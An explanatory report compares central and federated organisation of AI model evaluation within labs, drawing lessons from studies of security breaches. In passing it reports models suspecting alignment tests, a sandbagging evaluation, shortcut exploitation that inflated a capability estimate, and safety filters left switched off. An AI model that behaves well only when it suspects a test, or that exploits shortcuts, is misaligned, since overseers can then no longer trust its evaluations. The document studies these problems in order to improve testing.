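# Central and federated organisation of AI model evaluation within labs: consistency, coverage and the evidence from security

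## What labs test, and the central and federated ways of organising it

AI labs, the companies that build large general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous properties before and after release. This testing is usually called model evaluation. A big lab has many groups training, adapting and shipping models, so it has to decide whether to give the testing to one evaluation staff for the whole company, leave it to the groups that build the models, or divide it between them. A single staff can test every model in the same way but may not get to all of them. The groups that build the models can

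 cover every one, but they may each test differently, and they have launch dates to meet. Corporate and government security programmes have faced much the same choice for decades.

### Two kinds of test

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic division between dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to deceive, break rules or pursue aims its developers did not intend.

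One example of a capability test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam on virology with images. Human experts average 0.221 on it, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the document of test results that a lab publishes with a new model. Anthropic took this result, among others, as evidence that the model may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon.

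An alignment evaluation has to give the model some reason to misbehave. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes one by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Apollo indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to block its deployment or train the skill out of it, then checked whether it would fail on purpose. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison runs. This makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

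Shevlane and colleagues say evaluation results should inform four decisions: whether and how to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to tell outsiders, and how tightly to guard it against theft. Several labs now write down in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, and they use evaluations to check whether a model has reached them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model's cybersecurity skills could cause serious damage in the wrong hands, and it set up safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If an evaluation misses a danger, the lab releases the model with too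 little protection, while a false alarm wastes weeks and money.

### Why one lab has so much to test

A lab may announce only a few models a year, but its list of things to test is a good deal longer.

Some of the extra items are copies of a model that developers save during training, called snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots and bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It also tests a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, because a model's refusal to answer a question about weapons shows little about whether it could have answered. Refusals lowered enough of the biology results for Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The version tested can therefore differ from the one on sale, even when they share a name.

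Labs also have to decide whether small models need a full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that models expected to stay well below the frontier typically skip the full capability assessment. Labs with scattered research groups may set a threshold of computing power below which no assessment is due, with exceptions for specialised models such as those that learn mainly from biological sequences. This is reasonable for capabilities, because if a stronger model was safe to release, a weaker one probably is too. The same reasoning does not apply to alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model that did not advance the company's capability frontier, rates its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A product's tier also does not stay a good guide to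 its strength for long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, a higher-tier model that Opus 5.5 matched or beat on many evaluations.

After release, a team may also fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on a narrower set of data. Shevlane and colleagues argue that such an update calls for fresh evaluation.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory model versions that it does not intend to release. One of them, "Model 2", was in heavy use inside the company in August 2026 for coding, agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools) and generating data. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, reported for a Chinese business news site that it scored 62.8% on a set of 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, then the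 company's best released model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes another, Model 1, that Anthropic did not expect to use widely even internally. A lab that tested models only at release would have tested neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on how it covers unreleased models and on review before internal deployment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testing before release matters because a model that can act on its own or deceive its testers can pose a risk before anyone outside has access.

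The same trained model can become several products, or gain new abilities without further training. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers that training produces, and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Testing Mythos measures the model's underlying ability, while testing Fable shows whether the safeguards hold. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that a model with internet access can do more, including more harm, and so needs different and probably stricter tests. Results can also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and scores the result, and on the token budget, the amount of text the model can process, measured in word fragments. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which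 raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the top of the range.

The Frontier Model Forum says that comparing a model with earlier ones on automated tests takes days. A closer look at a model near a threshold takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something. Simulating a whole attack, with human volunteers working with and without the model, may be too expensive to do for every model.

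### Central, federated and mixed

A model team is a group in a lab that trains, fine-tunes or ships a model. The central group is the lab-wide evaluation staff, who do not report to any model team.

In a central organisation, a central group sets the rules and runs the evaluations. In a federated organisation, the central group sets the rules and offers shared services, such as a common harness or expert advice, while the model teams run the evaluations. In a mixed arrangement, the central group evaluates the riskiest models and audits the teams that evaluate the rest.

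In a federated lab, a team that skips a required test has broken a common rule, and somebody outside the team has the standing to say so. A decentralised lab has no common rules, so each team decides what to test, how, and what result would stop a launch. People often confuse the two, and the security trade press does too. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to centralized vs. federated security models* (a CISO is a company's chief information security officer) calls the federated approach "decentralized" while describing a central body that provides standards and oversight. What it calls "hybrid", with policy and core platforms at the centre and security staff inside the business units, is close to a federated model as defined here. Evidence about a "decentralised" or "hybrid" programme therefore needs checking against these definitions before anyone compares it with a lab.

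### Measuring coverage and consistency

Coverage is the share of due evaluations that a lab has completed, counted across models, versions and risk areas. Suppose a lab has 10 models, each in 3 versions, and must test every version in 4 risk areas. That makes 120 evaluations due, and if the lab completes 90, its coverage is 75%. The number due is hard to establish. If a research group has an untested experimental model that nobody put on the list, the evaluations due for that model are left out of the total, and the lab's reported coverage is too high.

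Consistency is the degree to which different teams testing the same model would reach the same result and decision. To measure it, a lab can give several teams the same fixed model, called a reference model, and compare their results. Suppose seven of ten teams conclude that the model is below the danger threshold and three conclude that it is above. Of the 45 possible pairs of teams, 21 agree on "below" and 3 agree on "above", so 24 pairs agree, or 53%. This is close to the 50% expected if each team decided by flipping a coin. When teams report scores instead, the lab can measure how widely the scores spread.

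Scores and decisions are worth measuring separately, because a change in scores may not change the decision. Anthropic has two implementations of the virology test. Mythos 5 scores higher than Opus 5 on the newer one, 0.59 to 0.55, but lower on the older one, 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and all four scores are far above the expert average, so the decision is the same with either implementation. Human judges can differ by much more. Two chemistry experts rated the help that Mythos 5.1 gave as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Scoring rules also affect results. OpenAI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 after excluding successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.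 Two teams with the same logs would have reported very different estimates if only one had counted those successes.

Labs sometimes have hardly any test scores to compare. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had run out of autonomy tests hard enough to separate its models, so it based a capability decision in its February 2026 risk report primarily on a survey of 16 staff. A shared harness does not make this kind of evaluation more consistent. The lab would need a common way to survey staff and turn their answers into a decision.

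Consistent results can also be wrong. If ten teams all use the same weak test, their results will agree, but they will all miss the same things. Such a test has low sensitivity, where sensitivity is the chance that an evaluation detects a dangerous property that is present.

### One lab, ten models

A hypothetical lab illustrates the trade-off between these quantities. It has ten models, two of which have a dangerous capability that nobody has found yet. The central group has enough staff to test five models, and it tests them all the same way, with a sensitivity of 90%. The model teams test all ten, each in its own way. Five teams have a sensitivity of 80%. The other five rush or use a poor harness, and have a sensitivity of 30%. The average across teams is 55%. For simplicity, the example assumes no false alarms.

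If the central group works alone and picks its five models at random, each dangerous model has a 50% chance of being tested, and the lab finds 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 dangerous models on average. The teams alone find 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. If the central group is good at guessing which models are dangerous, so that each dangerous one has an 80% chance of being tested, it finds 1.44. In the last row of the table, the central group tests its five models and the teams test the other five.

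| Who tests | Models tested | Found, if the central group picks blindly | Found, if it picks well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central group only | 5 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| Model teams only | 10 of 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Central group on 5, teams on the rest | 10 of 10 | 1.45 | 1.66 |

With these made-up numbers, the central group beats the teams once each dangerous model has more than a 61% chance (0.55 ÷ 0.9) of being on the group's list. The case for central testing therefore depends heavily on how well the group chooses, which in turn depends on what it knows about models it has not tested. The bottom row is slightly too favourable because it ignores the time spent auditing the teams. If the audits take the place of one of the central group's five evaluations, the blind-pick figure falls from 1.45 to 1.38, which is still the best in its column.

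The two arrangements also miss different things. Central testing misses models that are not on its list, such as small models, recent fine-tuned versions and internal tools, and any flaw in the central harness affects all five results. Team testing misses problems in models that have been marked as tested. Before any test, each model in this lab has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A clean result lowers that to about 2% if it comes from the central group, about 5% if it comes from a good team, and only 15% if it comes from a weak team. The lab's records would still show the weak team's model as evaluated. With 100% coverage and poor consistency, the lab's leaders cannot tell which clean results are reliable.

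### Why compare with security

A company's security group has the same kind of problem, because its few specialists cannot review products as fast as the many product teams ship them. Spreading skilled people across the business units instead is difficult, TechTarget notes, because they are hard to attract. Security teams also know that writing a rule is easier than confirming that it is followed, and AI labs are finding this out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors' chats ran without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. An internal setting had switched the filters off for about 50,000 contractors. The same setting switched off logging, 吕 adds, so ordinary monitoring missed the gap for almost a year. A later review found no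 evidence of misuse. Nobody had checked that the filters applied everywhere. They are a safeguard rather than an evaluation, but any required test could have the same weakness. Security programmes have years of surveys and breach studies on such gaps, but similar evidence about AI evaluation is scarce, so most of the lessons drawn from security are inferences. These are weakest for alignment evaluations, because ordinary software seldom behaves differently when it is audited, whereas GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in about half of Apollo's runs.

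## What studies of security programmes say about central and federated control

Studies of US universities, hospital groups and corporations found that organisations with more central control over their computing had fewer data breaches. A study of US federal agencies found something closer to the opposite. None of these studies directly compared a central security programme with a federated one, so their relevance to that comparison depends on what each one measured.

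### Universities, hospitals and corporations

In *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020) studied 504 US universities and colleges over four years. They found that institutions that made information technology (IT) decisions centrally had fewer breaches than those that left the decisions to their subunits. The difference was larger at public universities and at institutions that did more research or had more varied computing.

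Maryland Smith's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020) reports the researchers' explanation, which is mostly about specialists. A single department can rarely afford its own cybersecurity expert, while a central office can hire one and spread the cost. The central office can also warn every department when one finds a weakness. Both advantages should grow with the number of platforms and vendors that staff have to understand.

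This reasoning probably applies to AI labs. A team that fine-tunes a model for customer service is unlikely to employ a virologist. But a federated lab also has a central group, which can hire the virologist, advise the teams and pass on warnings. The reasoning is therefore an argument for having a central group, but it doesn't settle whether that group should run the tests itself.

Breaches are rare at any one university. A university reported two breaches in only one of the sample's 1,278 yearly observations, so the result concerns whether a university had a breach in a given year, not how many it had. A university that suffers a breach may spend heavily on security in the same year, which would make it look as though spending causes breaches. To avoid this reverse causation, the researchers did not compare breaches with conditions in the same year.

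Universities that centralise their IT may also differ in other ways that affect breaches. In EDUCAUSE Review's *IT Centralization Patterns and CIO Reporting*, 66.2% of 340 US institutions had centralised at least three-quarters of their IT, as had over 80% of the colleges that mainly award bachelor's and master's degrees. Comparing more and less centralised universities therefore partly means comparing teaching colleges with research universities, which hold more that is worth stealing. This difference cannot fully explain the association between centralised IT and fewer breaches, because Liu and colleagues found that the association was strongest among research-intensive institutions. Good management could still lead to both centralised IT and few breaches.

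In the EDUCAUSE figures, only 16.5% of institutions had fully centralised IT, and about four in five were between 25% and 99% centralised. A federated university, where the centre writes the policy and the departments run many of the services, could be almost anywhere in that range, and so could one with weak common rules or none. A finding that "more central" institutions do better may therefore mostly reflect the benefit of having common rules, which a federated lab also has.

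*IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), an earlier version of the research with 505 institutions, also examined outsourcing. Universities that hired an outside firm for information security were less likely to suffer a breach, even after the analysis corrected for universities choosing whether to outsource. Because an outside contractor has no authority over the departments, this suggests that some of the benefit of centralisation may come from specialist skill, wherever the specialists are employed.

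The hospital evidence is similarly ambiguous. Hüseyin Tanriverdi, Juhee Kwon and Ghiyoung Im studied 445 US hospital groups from 2009 to 2017. According to Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, groups that left strategic decisions to their member hospitals were more vulnerable to breaches than groups that made them at the corporate centre. The article also reports that groups with the greatest variety of patient referrals between hospitals were 29% more likely than average to be breached, but this figure does not measure the effect of decentralising decisions.

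Many of these groups grew through mergers and never standardised their technology afterwards. Leaving decisions to the hospitals may therefore be partly a sign of a recent or poorly integrated merger, which would raise the risk of a breach in other ways too.

The largest effect in the study came from a common data platform, such as a central data warehouse, which converts records from different hospitals into the same formats and standardises the security settings. The researchers estimated that such a platform would reduce breaches by up to 47% in the most complicated groups, but an ordinary group should expect a smaller reduction. *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems* (Tanriverdi, Kwon and Im, 2020), an earlier version of the study with 446 groups and 3,823 yearly observations, also found fewer breaches where the member hospitals used standardised security products.

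A hospital can send its records through a common platform and still run its own wards, clinics and much of its own IT. Similarly, a central group at a lab can provide a common harness and a single store of evaluation results while the model teams run the tests. The 47% figure therefore supports a well-equipped federated programme at least as strongly as a central one. *The Role of Enterprise Systems Sourcing on Cybersecurity Breaches*, by Chu and Cavusoglu, reports a similar result for business software. Firms that bought their main systems from fewer vendors had fewer breaches, which the paper attributes to compatible software being easier to manage.

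Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, used a matched sample of 456 US companies to estimate how several features of their IT related to the chance of a breach. The risk was lower in companies that concentrated their IT professionals and higher in those with a wider variety of applications. Both effects were stronger in companies with more physical equipment. This is only indirect evidence about who should be in charge, because a company can put all its IT staff in one building and still let every branch choose its own software.

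In the university and corporate studies, central control helped more where there was more variety or more equipment to manage, and the hospital platform helped most in the most complicated groups. An AI lab with many fine-tuned versions, internal tools and research models seems likely to benefit too. But a central IT office can write one security setting and apply it to thousands of machines with little extra work, whereas a central evaluation group needs staff time for each model that requires a close look. So although variety makes common rules more valuable to a lab, it also makes it harder for a small central group to do all the testing.

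### The federal agencies that did better when dispersed

*Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017), an earlier paper, reached a very different result. It used incident counts for 24 federal agencies from annual reports to Congress for 2012 to 2015. Agencies whose staff were more spread out across the country had fewer incidents, as did agencies with a wider range of functions.

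They measured the spread of staff as 1 − Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is the share of an agency's employees who work in state i. An agency with all its staff in Washington, D.C. scores 0. An agency split evenly between two states scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, and one split evenly between ten scores 0.9. The average score was about 0.8. They calculated the range of functions in the same way, using shares of the agency's budget.

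Their explanation comes from the economics of crime. An attacker will go ahead if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the attack plus the expected punishment. A single successful attack yields more when an agency keeps its valuable information in one place than when the information is scattered and the attacker has to plan several attacks, with a greater risk of getting caught. In 2015, intruders took sensitive information about more than 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. CC Daily's *After Canvas* (2026), an opinion piece about a breach of the Canvas teaching platform during finals week, also complains that centralisation concentrates value in higher education.

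This argument matters even if central organisations suffer fewer breaches. Pang and Tanriverdi cite a finding by Baskerville and colleagues that integrating IT systems leaves fewer weak points but increases the potential damage from a breach. The studies of universities, hospitals and corporations examine how likely a breach is, and Pang and Tanriverdi say they could not obtain the size of the incidents in their data. In a simple count, the theft of 22 million people's records and the loss of a laptop are each one incident. An organisation could therefore centralise, have fewer breaches and still lose more data. A flaw in a lab's central evaluation harness poses the same kind of danger.

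The estimated effect of dispersal, however, is implausibly large. The coefficient is −11.76 on the logarithm of total incidents, so a rise of 0.01 in the dispersal score goes with about 11% fewer incidents, and a rise of 0.1 with 69% fewer. Going from a fully concentrated agency to an average one would eliminate more than 99.9% of incidents. The method is probably the reason. Pang and Tanriverdi compare each agency with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between agencies. But as they point out, an agency cannot easily move its staff around the country in the short term, so the estimate rests on small yearly changes in the dispersal score.

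The study's other checks gave mixed results. In a statistical model designed for counts, the dispersal result held, but a wider range of functions was associated with more total incidents instead of fewer. Neither result appeared in a second dataset, on publicly known breaches of personal information at the same agencies. The study's journal version, *Strategic roles of IT modernization and cloud migration in reducing cybersecurity risks* (2022), highlights the findings on old systems and cloud computing and leaves out dispersal, although that may only reflect a narrower focus.

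One odd exception is that agencies that were more dispersed had more denial-of-service incidents, in which a flood of traffic makes a web server unavailable. These incidents are among the hardest to overlook, so the data would also look like this if dispersed agencies were worse at noticing quieter kinds. Comparing each agency with itself should remove any constant difference in how much agencies notice, so worse noticing can explain only part of the pattern, but it is a reason for caution.

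Even if the result is right, it concerns where people work and what an agency does. An agency with offices in 50 states can still have one security office that writes every rule and watches every network. The result is also compatible with the corporate study, because Mohsin and colleagues looked at the concentration of IT specialists, while Pang and Tanriverdi looked at the whole workforce. Going by these two studies, an organisation would benefit from spreading out its staff and data while keeping its security experts together.

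The reason for dispersal is weaker in AI evaluation, because no attacker is choosing labs to target by how they test. Having one group do all the evaluations does not make a dangerous capability more likely to appear in a model. Two parts of the argument still apply, though only by inference. A central group that holds helpful-only models and detailed results on weapons would be an attractive target for theft. And if a lab uses one style of test everywhere, a model has only one style to learn to recognise. Given how often GPT-5.5 showed signs of suspecting Apollo's alignment test, some variety between teams may be worth keeping for alignment evaluations, even if it makes them less consistent.

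### What security officials prefer, and what champions add

State governments face the choice closest to a lab's. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, co-produced by the association of state chief information officers (NASCIO), surveyed the security chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands about how they organise their work. Of their cybersecurity programmes, 65% were central, 33% (17 programmes) were federated and 2% (one programme) were decentralised. "Federated" means much the same in this survey as it does for a lab.

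When asked which arrangement would be most beneficial, 73% of survey respondents chose central and 27% chose federated. The central share had been 65% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. The rise since 2024 is about seven people, and the average state security chief in 2024 had been in the job for less than two years, so some of the change may come from different people answering.

More importantly, these officials would gain staff and authority from centralisation, and the survey did not ask agency heads, who would lose some. The officials' preference also does not seem to come from measured success. Only 22% of the security chiefs were very or extremely confident that their state's information was safe from cyberthreats, down from 48% in 2022. They have other explanations for this, including more sophisticated attacks, old systems and lack of money, so it does not show that central programmes fail.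 But half of them listed developing measures of effectiveness among their top initiatives for 2025 and 2026, which suggests that many did not yet have good ones.

The survey is more useful for showing what "central" means in practice. About 77% of the security chiefs were responsible for the executive branch of their state's government, and only 10% for all three branches. A central office may treat everyone within its reach alike but have no authority over the courts or the legislature. A lab's central group could similarly lack authority over a newly acquired company or contractors. States also do not centralise every function. Only 24% had a central privacy function, and 43% a central risk function.

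The answers on the preferred arrangement add up to 100% between central and federated, so they record no preference for a mixture. Duke University built something like a mixture for research data. *Protecting sensitive research data and meeting researchers needs* (2017) describes how the university classified its data by sensitivity and concentrated its security efforts on the high-risk data, which left researchers more freedom. A lab that sends its riskiest models to a central group would follow the same logic. The Duke paper describes a design but does not show that it reduced breaches.

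The best-known figures on federated control come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running survey in which assessors record which of more than 100 software security activities each firm carries out. Many of these firms have security champions, developers who take on security duties within a product team and link it to the security group. In BSIMM14 (2023), firms with champions carried out 25% more of these activities on average than firms without them.

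This comparison is decent evidence that security programmes with champions tend to do more activities. It cannot show that champions reduce breaches, because the score counts only activities. Having champions is itself one of those activities, which slightly raises the scores of firms that have them. Older and better-funded programmes are also more likely both to have champions and to do the other activities. An activity counts towards the score whether a firm does it very well or just well enough to satisfy the assessor. The equivalent for a lab would be to count the evaluations that each model team ran, which would measure the evaluations' coverage but not their sensitivity.

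Pang and Tanriverdi compared federal agencies' security ratings with their security incidents. Each agency has an inspector general, an independent watchdog, who rates its security controls from 0 to 100 using 91 measures. Agencies with higher ratings had fewer incidents involving lost, stolen or unauthorised equipment, and their older systems added fewer such incidents. The link with total incidents was weak. Still, unlike the BSIMM score, this outside rating of how well controls work has been compared with incidents. This modestly supports having someone outside the model teams rate their evaluations, whether a lab organises the work centrally or federally.

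### From breaches to missed capabilities

Before using any of this evidence, a lab has to match what each study measured to something in its own organisation.

| Source | What differed between organisations | Nearest equivalent in a lab | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Who makes IT decisions | Who sets the evaluation rules and chooses the tools | Breaches |
| Texas McCombs, on hospitals | Who makes strategic decisions, and whether hospitals share a data platform | Who decides on launches, and whether teams share a harness | Breaches |
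| Mohsin and colleagues | Where IT staff work | Where evaluation specialists work | Breaches |
| Pang and Tanriverdi | Where all staff work, and the range of functions | Where model teams work, and the range of products | Reported incidents |
| NASCIO and Deloitte | Who runs security services | Who runs evaluations | None |

NASCIO and Deloitte asked about the choice that separates a central lab from a federated one, but did not link it to any outcome. The breach studies report outcomes for other choices. A finding that central rules help does not favour either kind of lab, because both have such rules.

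Another difficulty is that central IT decisions mostly prevent breaches by removing weaknesses, as when an office makes every department install a software update. An evaluation only gives the lab information, which somebody then has to act on. None of these studies compared breaches at firms where a central team tests the software with breaches at firms where product teams test their own, which would be the closest security equivalent.

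A breach enters the data only if somebody discovers it. The Duke paper argues that decentralised IT is riskier, because installations vary more and someone is more likely to implement a standard badly, but also that disclosures of data are harder to discover there. Suppose that central and decentralised universities each suffer 10 breaches, and that the central ones discover 8 and the others 5. The central universities would look worse despite being equally safe. If central control cut their breaches from 10 to 6, they would discover about 4.8, and the 40% reduction would barely show in the data. If the Duke paper is right, Liu and colleagues may have understated the advantage of central control, and some of the dispersed federal agencies' good record may reflect breaches that nobody discovered.

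Incident counts depend as much on what counts as an incident as on how many are discovered. US agencies reported 77,183 incidents in 2015 and 30,899 in 2016, a 60% fall, after the government told them they no longer needed to report incidents that did not affect their operations. In the period that Pang and Tanriverdi studied, the official figures averaged nearly 2,000 incidents per agency per year, while the data on publicly known breaches had about one per agency every three years. Anyone comparing model teams by their number of "evaluation failures" would need the teams to agree first on what counts as one.

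AI labs are in a worse position than any of these organisations, because a missed dangerous capability may never come to light. Organisations sometimes discover a breach when stolen records turn up for sale or the thief demands a ransom. If an evaluation misses a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, the lab will find out only if somebody tests the model again, or if somebody uses that ability and investigators trace it back to the model. Misalignment is even harder to discover, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass the evaluation and might never cause an incident that anyone could connect to it.

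Retesting is the more practical source of data. A larger token budget or a better harness can reveal abilities that an earlier evaluation missed, and a lab could record these late discoveries by team, much as a security group records breaches. The figures would have the same bias as breach records, because a model team that never retested its models would have no late discoveries and would appear to have the best evaluations in the lab. For a fair comparison, the lab would have to retest a similar share of each team's models with the same effort.

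There are also too few large AI labs to repeat the university study with them. Researchers have some chance of separating the effect of central control from those of size, wealth and research activity when they can compare five hundred institutions, but not when they have only a handful. Better evidence would probably have to come from within a single lab, where the central group and the model teams could evaluate some of the same models without seeing each other's results.

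## How AI labs divide evaluation work today

Under Anthropic's published rules, two officers of the company make the final judgement on a model's risks. OpenAI's leads for different kinds of risk all report to one head of safety. Both labs therefore oversee their evaluations centrally. It is much less clear whether central staff or model teams run the tests, which determines whether a lab is central or federated.

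METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Google and Meta as well as at these two labs. It is about whether agents could start operating outside their company's control, not how the companies divide their testing. It gives no basis for classifying Google or Meta as central, federated or mixed, so the comparison below leaves them out, along with Microsoft and Amazon.

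### Who tests, and who can stop a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (effective July 8, 2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It describes how the company produces its regular Risk Reports, which assess its models together. In-house experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and release.

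The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing Anthropic, normally hear about the decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on its models adding little to the risk from other companies' models. The officer's duties include approving decisions on training and release, which suggests a veto, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

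The policy also does not specify who does the testing, since its "internal subject matter experts" could belong to a central group or to the model teams. Anthropic does have a dedicated risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that six METR staff received access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that team's. The team's existence makes a central arrangement more likely, but it could also be assembling results that the model teams produce, which would be closer to a federated arrangement.

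The policy also doesn't fix a list of tests. Anthropic thinks AI is developing too fast to specify in much detail in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold. The experts can therefore drop a test that has become too easy, as Anthropic's autonomy tests had by February 2026. This flexibility can make evaluations less consistent, because two groups of experts could choose different tests for the same model without either breaking a rule.

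At least once, Anthropic has separated the people who write a risk assessment from the people who check it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. Two colleagues who had not written the report reviewed it, and Anthropic published their review alongside one from METR.

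Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a central group. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and had passed the work to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different subjects.

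OpenAI has therefore divided the work by risk area, while a federated lab would divide it by model. Dividing by risk area can make testing more consistent, because one biology lead can apply the same test to every model, whereas ten model teams may each apply their own. The weakness is that somebody has to combine the results for each model. A model might fall slightly below the danger threshold in both cybersecurity and self-improvement and still be more worrying than either result suggests. Constantin concludes that no single team now has the whole picture. That may be too strong if Jain sees the results from all three areas, but OpenAI did not say in its reply how she combines them.

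The reply gives the leads' reporting line, but not whether their own staff run the tests or whether the leads can stop a release or only advise. OpenAI is a central lab if the leads' staff run the tests and are separate from the model teams, but it is closer to a federated one if the "existing teams" in the Financial Times report include teams that train and ship models. All three areas in the reply concern capabilities, so it is also unclear who is responsible for alignment evaluations.

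### What sets off a new assessment

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication, including small models. It also covers a model used only internally if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research without human involvement counts as meeting that test.

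Anthropic must sometimes write a separate analysis between reports, for example when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

All of these are deadlines for publishing an analysis. The policy sets no timetable for running the tests, although earlier versions did. The first version called for evaluations every three months, and the second, in October 2024, extended this to six. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy updates page the lapses it found before making the change. It completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that bring out the most a model can do. For example, testers did not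 always let the model reason step by step, or did not take the best of several attempts.

The late round did little harm, and Anthropic said the extra days had improved the tests. The weak elicitation was more serious because it can make a model score below its actual capability, although Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely. The company said it lengthened the interval partly to avoid rushed elicitation. A lab that judges its model teams on whether they finish on time should expect the same pressure to rush, which would raise recorded coverage but make the tests less likely to detect capabilities.

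The rule for internal models is partly circular, because Anthropic has to determine that a model is unusually risky before the policy requires it to publish the analysis of that risk. The rule works if a quick early check is good at picking out the risky models, and the central group's results in the ten-model example depended on the same condition. It worked for Model 2, an internal model slightly ahead of Anthropic's best released one, since the August 2026 Risk Report discusses that model at length. The policy has no separate trigger for fine-tuned versions. A publicly released version would count as a deployed model, but Anthropic can analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

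How firmly these rules bind Anthropic is also disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the rules for internal models depend on the voluntary policy, which the board can change in consultation with the trust.

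An early assessment can also trigger a deeper one, as happened with OpenAI's model Astra. The early assessment suggested that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that Astra met that level, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards.

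According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold before the release decision. This suggests that a warning during training can affect how a company trains a model and not only when it launches, which is all a team can delay if it tests only the finished model.

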